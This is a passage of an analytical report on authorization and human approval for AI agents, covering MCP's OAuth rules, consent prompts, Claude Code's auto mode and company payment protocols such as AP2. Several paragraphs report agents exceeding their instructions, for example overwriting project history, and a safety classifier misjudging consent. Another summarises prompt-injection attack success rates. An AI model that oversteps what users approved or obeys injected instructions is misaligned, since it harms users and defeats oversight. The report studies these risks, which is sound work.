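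Sohail's small sample shows the effect of a default. Of the 56 servers hosted by Smithery, a company that runs MCP servers for developers, 53 asked for credentials and none was open. Of the 20 hosted elsewhere, only 10 asked for credentials and 7 were open. Smithery puts its own OAuth system in front of every server, so its customers get protection without setting it up. Sohail cautions that careful developers may also be more likely to choose such a host. The specification left OAuth optional, so Smithery's protection went beyond what MCP required. The paper incorrectly describes OAuth as compulsory for hosted servers from June 2025.

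It is harder to tell which version deployed servers follow. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* identified 12,520 services by 28 April 2026 and put 89.4% of them on the March 2025 version. Wiz found that nearly all exposed servers still negotiated the November 2024 version. Both could be right, because under the old handshake the client proposed a version and the server repeated it if it could, so a scanner's results depend heavily on the version it proposes. Neither result shows which authorization rules a server follows.

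### Who decides

Anthropic controlled MCP when it launched. In December 2025 the company gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and Block. The move makes it harder for Anthropic to take the protocol back, but the same maintainers still control the technical text, including the authorization rules. The new fund's board handles money and membership.

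Most of the people who shaped these rules worked for companies that would use them. Parecki, who works for Okta, thanked nine others for the June 2025 changes, including David Soria Parra of Anthropic, one of MCP's two creators, and Den Delimarsky, then at Microsoft. Parecki wanted the rules to fit existing OAuth systems, and people who build such systems were well placed to help. Their employers also stood to gain, because companies can sell separate authorization servers.

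The November 2025 revision formalized the project's governance, including its working groups and interest groups (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anyone can propose a change in public, but a small group, the Core Maintainers, makes the final decision. This is faster than the IETF's rough consensus, but unlike IETF working groups, the maintainers don't have to answer every technical objection before going ahead.

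MCP has had a deprecation policy since July 2026. A feature is active, deprecated or removed, and it must normally stay deprecated for at least twelve months before removal. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027 as the earliest that can remove dynamic registration. The Core Maintainers may wait longer, and they have not yet removed any feature under the policy. Developers still get more notice than OAuth ever gave for the implicit grant, which has no removal date in the 2012 standard.

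### Repair dates and the argument about speed

| Weakness in MCP | Enters the protocol | Rules change | Major products refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorization rules | November 2024 | March 2025, as an option | No common date; 40.55% of live servers were open in the May 2026 study |
| No explicit audience restriction | March 2025 | June 2025: MUST | No known date |
| Dynamic registration | March 2025: SHOULD | November 2025: MAY; July 2026: deprecated | No common date; removal from the text possible from July 2027 |
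| No specific issuer check | March 2025 | July 2026: clients MUST check a name if they receive one | No common date; authorization servers may still omit the name |
| Bearer tokens | March 2025 | No change | No date |

Critics of MCP's speed can point out that most of these weaknesses were already known. The IETF had published the method for audience restriction five years before MCP adopted OAuth, and the field for the issuer check three years before. MCP's designers also knew in November 2024 that the protocol lacked authorization, but they released it and left the problem for later. The harm shows in the static keys that developers copied from the first examples. The rules still depend on two unfinished IETF documents, OAuth 2.1 and Client ID Metadata Documents, and the July 2026 text cites an outdated draft of OAuth 2.1.

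The maintainers, however, repaired the text quickly. They added audience restriction twelve weeks after the first OAuth rules appeared. They went from recommending dynamic registration to deprecating it in 16 months, while the IETF took more than twelve years to advise against the implicit grant. A slower group might have written better rules in 2024, but in the meantime assistants would probably have connected to tools through dozens of private methods, which nobody could have fixed with one revision.

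Both arguments are sound, but the second applies mainly to the document. In the May 2026 study, 46% of the OAuth servers still advertised dynamic registration, several months after MCP had stopped recommending it. An operator that dropped dynamic registration now would lose any client with neither a metadata document nor an advance registration, so it has the same reason to wait as the ten calendar services. A few maintainers can agree on a revision quickly, but thousands of server operators have to act separately to adopt it.

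## Human approval in agent specifications and in practice

MCP's authorization rules let a user approve scopes but not individual actions. Other parts of MCP and several other standards do cover approval of actions. They differ in who shows the request to the user, who checks the answer, and whether the service can tell that a person approved. None of them can make the user read the request, and recent figures from coding agents suggest that many people stop reading.

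### Three things called approval

In the dinner errand, "approval" could mean the answer to any of these questions:

| Kind of approval | What the user sees | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting an application | "Connect Dinner Assistant to your booking account?" | Whatever the assistant does there |
| A class of actions | "Let Dinner Assistant make bookings and pay deposits?" | The restaurant, the date, the amount and the number of bookings |
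| One action | "Pay 40 euros to Restaurant Luna for a table for four on Friday at 19:30?" | Only what the screen leaves out, such as the cancellation terms, provided the service enforces the rest |

An OAuth consent page usually combines the first two. Approving a connection to an MCP server can cover more than the user expects, because the server's list of tools may change later. For example, a server that could only search for restaurant tables when the user connected might later add a tool that cancels bookings.

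Products also blur the difference between approving a single action and approving a class of actions. A "don't ask again" button turns approval of one payment into approval of all similar ones. A class can be narrow, such as deposits of up to 50 euros this week. Payment mandates and the "missions" in AAuth, a proposed agent protocol, also let a person set limits in advance.

### MCP's confirmation prompts

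Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July revision, recommends "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". It also recommends confirmation prompts and showing users a tool's inputs before the client sends them to the server. All of these are SHOULDs, and each product decides how to interact with its users. The July revision tightened several authorization rules but did not change the sentence about a human in the loop, which was already in the November 2025 version.

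Very different products can comply with this wording. One passage recommends prompts "for operations" and another only for "sensitive operations", which it doesn't define. Letting a user deny an action is also weaker than requiring the user to approve it, since a product might comply by offering a stop button that nobody presses. A server may describe how a tool behaves, but clients MUST treat the description as untrusted unless they trust the server, so they can't always rely on servers to identify dangerous tools.

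The assistant displays the prompt and checks the user's answer. It then sends the booking server the name of the tool and its inputs, such as the restaurant and the 40 euros. The message has no standard field for recording approval, so the server receives the same message whether the user read a prompt or had turned prompts off.

An official extension, MCP Apps, also lets servers supply small web pages for the assistant to display. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), actions started from these pages go through the same consent path as any other tool call. A server therefore can't bypass the assistant's approval prompt by drawing its own "Pay" button, but this only protects users if the assistant asks for approval of tool calls.

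### Questions from the server

MCP servers can ask the user a question through the assistant, a feature called elicitation. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), a booking server could confirm the deposit like this:

1. The assistant asks the server to book the table.
2. The server replies that it needs an answer first and sends the question "Pay a deposit of 40 euros?"
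3. The assistant shows the question, names the server that is asking, and offers ways to decline or cancel.
4. The user accepts, and the assistant repeats the booking request with the answer attached.

The server relies on the assistant to report whether the user accepted, declined or closed the question, and the assistant could invent the answer. The repeated request contains the booking details again, so the server has to check that they still match its question. The server can give the assistant a block of data about the paused request to send back with the answer. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a demonstration that adds a keyed signature to this data, so that the assistant can't alter it unnoticed. Forms can also contain default answers, which clients SHOULD fill in, so a poorly designed server might present its approval box already ticked.

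MCP added a stronger version in November 2025, in which the server sends the user to a web page. MCP requires this for passwords, access tokens and payment credentials. The client MUST show the full address and get the user's consent before opening the page, and MUST open it in a way that prevents the client and the language model from seeing its contents. The server MUST check that the person who opens the page is the user the assistant is working for. Otherwise, an attacker could start a request and trick somebody else into completing it.

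If the user approves the deposit on the booking server's own page, the server receives the click directly. The assistant's "accept" message only means that the user agreed to open the page.

Assistants don't have to support elicitation. If one doesn't, the server has to refuse the booking, find another way to ask, or go ahead without asking. Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to code editors, has based its elicitation rules on MCP's July text, so MCP's choices have already spread to another protocol.

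### Consent at the authorization server

With OAuth, the authorization server displays the consent page and checks the answer, so a dishonest assistant can't just make up the user's approval. But the service receives only the resulting token. The 2012 standard lets the authorization server establish approval without asking the user, and many servers skip the page for an application the user has approved before. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* that servers record consent internally but typically don't pass the record on.

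An ordinary scope also can't express "40 euros to this restaurant". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, IETF RFC 9396, May 2023) adds a field that can. Its example is a payment of 123.50 euros to "Merchant A", with the merchant's account number. The authorization server MUST refuse a request with fields it doesn't recognize, and when it asks for consent, it MUST present everything the client has requested. The token then carries or refers to the approved details, which the authorization server and the bank enforce together.

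The format allows precision but doesn't require it. Another example in RFC 9396 is a request for permission to withdraw US dollars from an account, with no amount or recipient. Each service defines its own types of request, and there is no standard way to decide whether one request is broader than another. The RFC's example token lasts an hour, so the bank also has to prevent the client from using it to pay twice. Even so, RFC 9396 gives the user, the authorization server and the bank the same amount and payee to work from, which a scope does not. The bank still can't tell from these details alone whether a person approved them.

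Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which the OpenID Foundation completed in 2021, lets the user approve a request on a separate device. The assistant tells the authorization server which user it is acting for. The server sends a request to the user's phone and checks the response. The assistant then receives a token, and the service again receives only that token. This suits a voice assistant, which has no browser to open. A CIBA request can include the details from RFC 9396, so the phone can show the restaurant and the price, but CIBA alone doesn't require those details.

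A user may also receive a request on their phone that they did not start. In September 2022, an intruder with an Uber contractor's password triggered repeated login requests until the contractor accepted one. Those requests were for signing in, not for approving payments, but an approval prompt sent to a phone has the same weakness.

### The false Google Docs

On 3 May 2017, many Gmail users received an invitation, apparently from someone they knew, to open a shared document. The link led to Google's real consent page, where an application named "Google Docs", which had no connection to Google, asked for permission to read, send and delete their email and to manage their contacts. When a user agreed, the application sent the same invitation to the user's contacts. Google stopped the attack within about an hour and said it had affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users, which could be up to about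 a million people.

OAuth worked as designed. Google's own server displayed the page, and the token went to the application the user had approved. Two-step sign-in didn't help, because the attacker didn't need to steal a password. The weakness was that Google had let an outsider register an application under the name of a Google product. André DeMarre had described this kind of attack on the OAuth working group's mailing list in October 2011, more than five years before the attack. Google tightened its checks on application names afterward, and in July 2017 it began showing a warning page for applications it hadn't verified.

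Security staff call this consent phishing. Requiring users to approve each action might have slowed the attack, since a prompt reading "Send this message to 300 people" is hard to mistake for opening a document. Consent pages may be even less useful for AI assistants, because a general-purpose assistant has a plausible reason to request almost any permission.

### Signed records of consent

Liu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, want the authorization server to sign a record of the user's consent and pass it to the service in the token. The record contains the text the user saw, how the user responded and when. In their example, the text is "Add items under $50 to cart" and the user clicked a button. Services MAY verify the record.

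The signed record would let a service see that the authorization server logged asking someone for approval. Liu and colleagues say the signature doesn't prove that the user consented, because a compromised or dishonestly run server could fabricate the record. Even an accurate record may describe a user who never clicked anything, since one suggested value for the user's response is "implicit_consent". The record can optionally note how far the system interpreted the request, for example by turning "cheap headphones" into a limit of 50 dollars.

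*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, weakens the proposal further by making consent records a SHOULD and support for CIBA a MAY. It also includes tokens that an administrator assigns or a company configures in advance, without the user's consent. The proposal requires the server to record exactly what the user saw, but the framework recommends using identifiers in place of descriptions that may contain personal data. An identifier such as "operation 417" protects the diner's privacy but is poor evidence of what the diner read.

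A signature from the user's side would depend less on the authorization server. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft from August, defines approval as a signature over the exact action, made only after verifying the user. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) had proposed a signed object that would let a person confirm an agent's decision before it took effect and could also keep the user's private information from the agent. That draft expired in April 2026.

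### CHAP

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) is an open proposal for recording what people decide when they work with agents. In one example, a support agent drafts a reply to a customer and proposes a refund, and a reviewer changes the wording and the amount and gives a reason. Most systems would save only the final text, but CHAP records an "override" containing the exact changes, the reason, and whether the reviewer kept the agent's basic decision. A manager can then see whether the agent tends to make bad decisions or only explains good ones poorly.

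The team's own software displays the draft and collects the answer. A program called the coordinator checks the messages and adds them to a log. An outside service, such as the bank that pays the refund, can't tell that a person approved unless someone gives it the record.

Approval is also optional in CHAP. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony*, which Shahid wrote in October, lists seven mandatory functions, including creating a task and reading the log. Approving, rejecting and overriding are in an optional add-on, and signatures and verified identities are in others. A product can therefore support the mandatory part of CHAP without recording any approvals. Shahid and colleagues also state that CHAP doesn't defend against a person who approves something without reading it.

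| Mechanism | Who displays the request | Who checks the answer | Can the service tell that a person approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP confirmation prompt | The assistant | The assistant | No |
| MCP question in a form | The assistant | The server, through the assistant | Only from the assistant's report |
| MCP question on a web page | The web page, often the server's own | The server | Yes, if it runs the page and checks the user |
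| OAuth consent page | The authorization server | The authorization server | No |
| RFC 9396 | The authorization server | The authorization server; the service helps enforce the details | No, but it can see what the token permits |
| CIBA | The user's phone | The authorization server | No |
| Signed consent record | The authorization server | The authorization server | Only from the authorization server's report |
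| CHAP with the review add-on | The team's software | The coordinator | Only if it receives the record |

### What people did with earlier prompts

Android used to list an app's permissions once, before installation. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list when installing an app, and 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

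In 2015 Primal Wijesekera and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones that recorded how apps used their permissions. At least 80% of them would have blocked at least one use if the phone had asked. They had agreed to a class of actions that included some they didn't want. That year, Android began asking about sensitive permissions while an app was running.

People heed some browser warnings. Devdatta Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in 2013. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty certificates, but less than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings in either browser. Certificate warnings were often false alarms, which probably taught people to dismiss them. Firefox users clicked through only 33% of certificate warnings, partly because Firefox could remember exceptions and so showed fewer repeat warnings. When Felt and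 colleagues redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, nearly 30% more users chose the safe option, although most still didn't understand the danger.

### What people do with coding agents

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than phones did. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

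Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, so they exercise judgement when they have something substantial to judge. However, many people probably reject a plan because they want different software rather than because they see a danger.

Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

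Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so 13.6% may underestimate the rate for ordinary users. The decline during a session is stronger evidence of prompt fatigue, although testers may also have grown tired of the task itself.

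Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

The classifier also makes mistakes about consent. In the earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. In most of these misses, it recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history, but the classifier treated approval of a class of actions as approval of that particular one.

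Anthropic commissioned a separate evaluation of attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode's review, only 0.09% succeeded on average against the newest models, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review reduced successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%. The evaluators had optimized their attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since changed its reviewer.

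Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, unless users or administrators had already chosen another setting. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users can still interrupt it, so auto mode arguably preserves the "ability to deny" that MCP recommends. But Anthropic, which created MCP, now ships a default that drops most of the confirmation prompts the same passage recommends.

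### Fewer prompts or compulsory approval

Supporters of compulsory approval can argue that users should make the final decision because they bear the loss when an agent pays the wrong restaurant or deletes the wrong files. When a company replaces the user's decision with its own classifier, one mistake can affect every customer, and an attacker who finds a gap can exploit it repeatedly. The company also has a commercial reason to interrupt people less. Anthropic says its business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't.

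The tester study nevertheless gives little support for asking people to approve every command. Testers stopped only six commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode for every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Such a requirement would also push more users to switch prompts off.

Restricting what an agent can access removes the need for many approval prompts. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing commands, which limits their access to files and the network, had reduced these prompts by 84% in its internal use. Users can also supervise an agent by interrupting it rather than approving each action. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, experienced Claude Code users approved everything automatically in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but interrupted the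 agent more often.

Neither set of figures justifies removing people from rare, serious decisions. The testers faced dozens of routine commands, while a diner might see one request a week to pay a deposit. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

European payment law offers a useful compromise by requiring approval where a mistake costs money, without making people confirm every small purchase. Since 2019, banks have generally had to show customers the amount and payee of an online payment and tie the approval to both, so that changing either invalidates it. One exemption covers payments of up to 30 euros, with limits on repeated use. The 40-euro deposit would be too large for that exemption, although another might apply. Agent standards could take the same approach to deleting shared files, sending private data to a new recipient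 and granting another agent access.

### What a protocol can guarantee

A protocol can tie approval to the exact amount and recipient and require the service to reject anything else. It can also ask the user for approval without going through the assistant, as CIBA and MCP's web pages do. Signatures can make later changes to the record detectable and show which server or device signed the approval.

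The product's design determines how many approval prompts people see, which answer is easiest to click and whether they can understand the text. The software that displays the prompt also has to describe the action accurately. If it shows "Pay 40 euros" but signs a request for 400, the signature is valid even though the user approved a different amount. A separate trusted display reduces this risk, but the user still has to notice that the amount is wrong.

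For serious actions, a standard way for services to require and verify human approval would help more than a stricter rule for MCP's confirmation prompts. At present, each server that needs to verify approval, such as a booking server taking a deposit, has to arrange its own approval page.

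## Agent payment and sign-in protocols written by companies

MCP has no standard way to prove to a booking server that a person approved a deposit. Companies that earn money from online purchases have written their own protocols, and some of these provide that proof. Google's covers payment, OpenAI and Stripe's covers checkout, and Visa's helps shops recognize agents. The newest, from Meta and the customer-service company Sierra, covers signing in. Under all four, who pays when an agent makes a mistake mostly depends on existing rules.

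### Four protocols and their owners

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms supported it, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. AP2 puts the user's approval into signed records called *mandates*. Version 0.2, which *Connect Google Payment with AI Agents* (2026) dates to April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away. Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards. According to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026), an unofficial site, Mastercard and Visa chair one of the two working groups developing it. The site lists Google, OpenAI and the pharmacy company CVS Health as chairs of the other, and Amazon as one of its vice-chairs.

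OpenAI and the payment processor Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) on 29 September 2025, along with Instant Checkout, which let people buy things inside ChatGPT. The buyer confirms the purchase in the chat. The seller then receives a payment token and charges it through its own processor. The payments company Eco describes the token as tied to one merchant and one amount. The seller remains the "merchant of record", the business responsible for refunds and disputes. The protocol's website advertises this to agent makers as a way to "embed commerce without becoming the merchant of record". OpenAI retired Instant Checkout in March 2026, but work on the protocol continued. The vendor xpay's guide, *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol*, lists a revision from April and names Meta as a third maintainer.

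In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced on 14 October 2025, an agent signs its requests and the shop checks the signature. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* presents this as a way to tell "Visa-approved AI agents" from harmful bots. The signature identifies the software but doesn't prove that the user approved a particular purchase.

The Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, came a year later. Sierra's page of posts by its co-founder, *Bret Taylor*, dates the announcement to 6 October 2026, the first draft to 9 October and version 1.0 to 13 November. Early partners included Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. A participating company publishes a file that tells agents how to sign in and what they may do. According to the project's website, users sign in through OAuth on the company's own page and choose what access to grant.

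| | Published by | Run by | What the user approves | Who holds the credential | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Google, September 2025 | FIDO Alliance working groups | One purchase, or limits for a later one, in a signed mandate | A credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Outside the protocol; mandates serve as evidence |
| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe, September 2025 | OpenAI, Stripe and Meta | One purchase, by confirming it in the assistant | The payment provider, which issues a limited token | The seller handles disputes under existing payment rules |
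| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, October 2025 | Visa | Nothing; the agent signs | The agent holds its own signing key | Existing card rules |
| Personal Agent Protocol | Sierra, Meta and partners, October 2026 | Sierra and Meta lead | Access to an account; single actions through an extension | The agent holds a token for the account | Not settled |

### The Personal Agent Protocol's first five weeks

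Parts of this protocol are stronger than MCP. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software that implements the October draft. It ties session tokens to a key with DPoP. Each company also sees a different ID for the same user, which makes it harder for companies to match their records. An extension lets a company propose a serious action, and the user approves that exact version.

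The website also describes a weaker method, in which the agent signs in for the user with an email address and password if the company allows it. OAuth was meant to end this practice. Charles's software never passes the password to the language model, which helps, but the rest of the agent's software presumably still has to handle it.

The October draft of the Personal Agent Protocol let users choose only between read-only and write access, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) from the independent tracker poppy.md. Version 1.0 allows finer permissions, such as seeing orders without changing them. But signed approvals, and payments tied to them, are still planned for later, according to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR. The post also reports a check on 17 November of the files of three Shopify shops and the banking service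 Mercury. All four were still on version 0.4, which an agent built only for version 1.0 can't use.

Five weeks was enough to fix an obvious shortcoming in the permissions, but the partners launched before the strongest form of approval was ready. MCP's designers similarly chose to release its first version without authorization.

### A deposit with the user present

Suppose the dinner assistant finds a table at Restaurant Luna, which wants a deposit of 40 euros. The purchase in AP2's *Flow Examples* runs roughly like this when the user is there to approve it:

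1. The assistant arranges the booking. The restaurant sends back a signed checkout, which states the table, the time and the price.
2. The assistant drafts a Checkout Mandate, which authorizes the booking, and a Payment Mandate, which authorizes paying for it. Both are tied to a fingerprint of the restaurant's checkout.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen on the user's phone, displays the details. The user confirms with a face scan or something similar, and the screen's software signs both mandates.
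4. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, here the user's digital wallet. The wallet checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The assistant sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the restaurant, which compares the fingerprint with its own checkout and requests the payment.
6. The restaurant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the 40 euros. The processor and the restaurant each sign a receipt.

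If the assistant tried to use these mandates for a 400-euro checkout, the fingerprints would not match and the restaurant would have to refuse. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the assistant as a potential attacker, so ordinary code, not a language model, must run the trusted surface and check the mandates.

The fingerprint also protects privacy by letting the payment companies link a payment to a booking without seeing the whole order. Someone might still guess an order by computing the fingerprints of likely ones. AP2 prevents this by requiring the restaurant to use a type of signature that contains a random element.

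### The same deposit with the user absent

If Luna is full, the user might ask the assistant to take any table that comes free overnight.

1. The user approves "open" mandates that contain limits, such as a table for four on Friday evening and a deposit of at most 50 euros. The mandates name the assistant's public key.
2. The user goes to bed. At two in the morning a table comes free, and the restaurant signs a checkout for 40 euros.
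3. The assistant drafts "closed" mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key.
4. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the wallet, and the open and closed Checkout Mandates to the restaurant. Each checks that the purchase is within the user's limits.

The restaurant or the wallet can also return an error that brings the user back to approve the final booking.

An assistant might use the same open mandates to pay deposits at two restaurants. AP2 forbids the assistant to present the mandates again unless the first attempt was rejected, but it relies on the assistant to follow this rule, even though it treats the assistant as a potential attacker. The wallet could enforce the rule if it kept a record of the mandates it had accepted.

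Another weakness in both versions of the purchase is that the signature in the user's name doesn't have to come from a key the user controls. In what AP2 calls the Trusted Agent Provider model, the company behind the assistant signs with its own key, and everyone else relies on its word that the user agreed. AP2 also lets one company play several or all of the roles. Google, for instance, makes both an assistant and a digital wallet. If a user disputes a payment, the assistant's maker could be the same company that displayed the request, signed the approval and checked the signature.

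| Property | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen credential is useless | Mostly holds; copied mandates fit only one checkout | Holds unless the thief also gets the assistant's key |
| A credential works at one service only | Holds | Only if the user's limits name the restaurant |
| Authority is minimal and only narrows | Holds for the purchase | Depends on the limits; AP2 doesn't cover passing mandates to another agent |
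| A person approves the actual action | Holds if the trusted surface is honest and the user reads it | Fails; the user approves a class of actions |
| The user can withdraw permission with effect | Little to withdraw, since approval and payment come close together | Weak; a short expiry is recommended |
| A record shows who acted for whom | Mostly holds, through mandates and receipts | Mostly holds, with separate signatures for the limits and the purchase |

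AP2 does much better here than MCP's authorization rules, but its task is easier. Software can check the price and seller of a purchase, whereas a request like "Tidy up my calendar" has neither.

### Amazon's ban on Muse

A shop can also refuse to deal with an agent. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for phones, in September 2026. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, reported on 22 September that Amazon had banned Muse and Shopify had welcomed it. Shopify's software runs many independent online shops, and Albu (2026), in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*, explains that Muse users would be able to pay at those shops through Shopify's checkout.

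Amazon had already objected to Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on a user's behalf. It argued that such agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate", as food delivery apps do with restaurants, and complained that Comet gave customers a worse shopping experience. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported a temporary order against Perplexity in March, but an appeals court overturned it in August.

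Meta argues for admitting agents in the Personal Agent Protocol, which it announced with Sierra two weeks after the reports of the ban. On the protocol's website, Meta and Sierra argue that companies today can only block an agent or let it sign in as the user with full access. Companies then work to detect agents, and agents work to avoid detection. Meta and Sierra want options in between. A hotel, for example, could let any agent search for rooms but require the user's approval for a booking.

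Both companies also have commercial reasons. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* points out that outside agents threaten Amazon's advertising, its customer data and its direct relationship with shoppers. RetailWire quotes a passage from the Perplexity dispute saying that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements. Amazon has its own experimental agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites. In January 2026, some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products in Buy for Me without asking. Meta needs access to shops because a personal agent is much less useful if major retailers block it.

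Amazon's demand for openness is still reasonable, because a shop that can't tell an agent from a customer has trouble investigating fraud or stopping a faulty program. The Personal Agent Protocol even follows Amazon's main principle by letting each company decide which agents to admit, so Amazon could adopt the protocol and keep refusing Muse.

However, an agent that identifies itself is easier to exclude. If shops use identification mainly to keep out competitors, companies have a reason to hide their agents, and the security benefit disappears. Users may also lose privacy. Flanagan warns in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that information exchanged to establish trust in an agent could let services connect one person's activities across many sites. An agent's instructions might reveal a medical condition or a job search that a list of visited pages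 would not.

### Liability and 3-D Secure

Card networks, by contrast, want more purchases to go through their systems, and for that banks and shops need to know who will pay for fraud. They had earlier addressed this for online shopping with 3-D Secure, which Visa introduced in 2001 as Verified by Visa and Mastercard sold as SecureCode. At checkout, the shop sent customers to a page from their bank, which asked for a password.

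Shops normally bore the loss when someone used a stolen card number online. If a shop used 3-D Secure, the loss generally moved to the customer's bank. This was often true even when the customer had never signed up for 3-D Secure and no password was checked, so the shop could avoid the loss without any improvement in security.

Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University criticized 3-D Secure in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* (2010). The password page often appeared inside the shop's page, with no address bar, so customers couldn't tell whether it came from their bank. Some banks let people choose a password during a purchase after answering simple questions, such as their date of birth, which a thief might also know. Some banks used the password as a reason to hold customers responsible for fraud. Murdoch and Anderson concluded that 3-D Secure "has lousy technology,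 but got the economics right" for banks and merchants. Better-designed sign-in systems had failed because nobody had the same incentive to adopt them.

The British card industry replied that losses from online, telephone and mail-order card fraud had fallen by 19% in 2009, from £328.4 million to £266.4 million, and gave 3-D Secure part of the credit. It also credited better fraud screening by shops and banks, so the figures don't show how much the password contributed.

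In October 2016 EMVCo, a standards company owned by the card networks, published an improved version of the technology, which gives the bank more information about the purchase and the device. The bank can let a low-risk payment through without interrupting the customer, or ask for approval in its own app. Visa and Mastercard ended support for the old version in October 2022, almost thirteen years after Murdoch and Anderson's criticism. By then, European law required banks to tie approval to the amount and the payee. In 2024 European regulators reported that card fraud was about ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where those rules may not apply. Such payments differ in other ways too, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

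The history supports Murdoch and Anderson's claim that a liability rule can spread a weak design. It also shows that the same system can use a better design once regulators require one.

The corresponding danger in AP2 is that a signed mandate becomes grounds for refusing a refund. The specification describes mandates and receipts as a "non-repudiable picture of the transaction" but leaves dispute handling to others. A user might approve a 50-euro limit and receive a restaurant booking that meets every condition but is plainly not what they wanted. The signatures would then be evidence in the restaurant's favor. Under European law, a record that someone used a payment method does not necessarily prove that the customer authorized the payment. This rule helps users whose approval was forged more than users who did sign the limits.

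### What competition has done so far

The published designs are some evidence that competition can improve protection. ACP limits its payment token to one merchant and amount, AP2 ties open mandates to the assistant's key, and the Personal Agent Protocol's draft included DPoP from the start. MCP's authorization rules require none of these protections. Companies adopted them without waiting for a regulator, probably because stolen payment credentials cost shops, banks and payment companies money.

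Protections against the assistant or its maker are less consistent. AP2 accepts a company's signature in place of the user's, and the Personal Agent Protocol allows password sign-in and has postponed signed approvals. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, expects most customers to accept the recommended permissions, so whoever sets them would in effect set the standard. This is a consultant's forecast, but it fits what happened with OAuth and email.

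Companies might choose the most lenient protocol, but that is a further inference. A shop that wants sales might accept all four, and an agent could then pick the one with the fewest requirements, much as old clients kept bearer tokens in use. But the protocols partly do different jobs and can work together, so they compete less directly than two versions of TLS did. Nobody has yet published a comparison of fraud or mistaken purchases under each protocol.

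The card networks could influence the outcome more than the specifications do. If they moved fraud losses away from shops only when the user had signed a mandate with their own key, shops would ask for such signatures and wallet makers would have a good reason to supply them. If the networks did the same for a company's signature, most assistants would probably use that because it is easier to set up.

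## The IETF's attempts to standardize agent authorization in 2026

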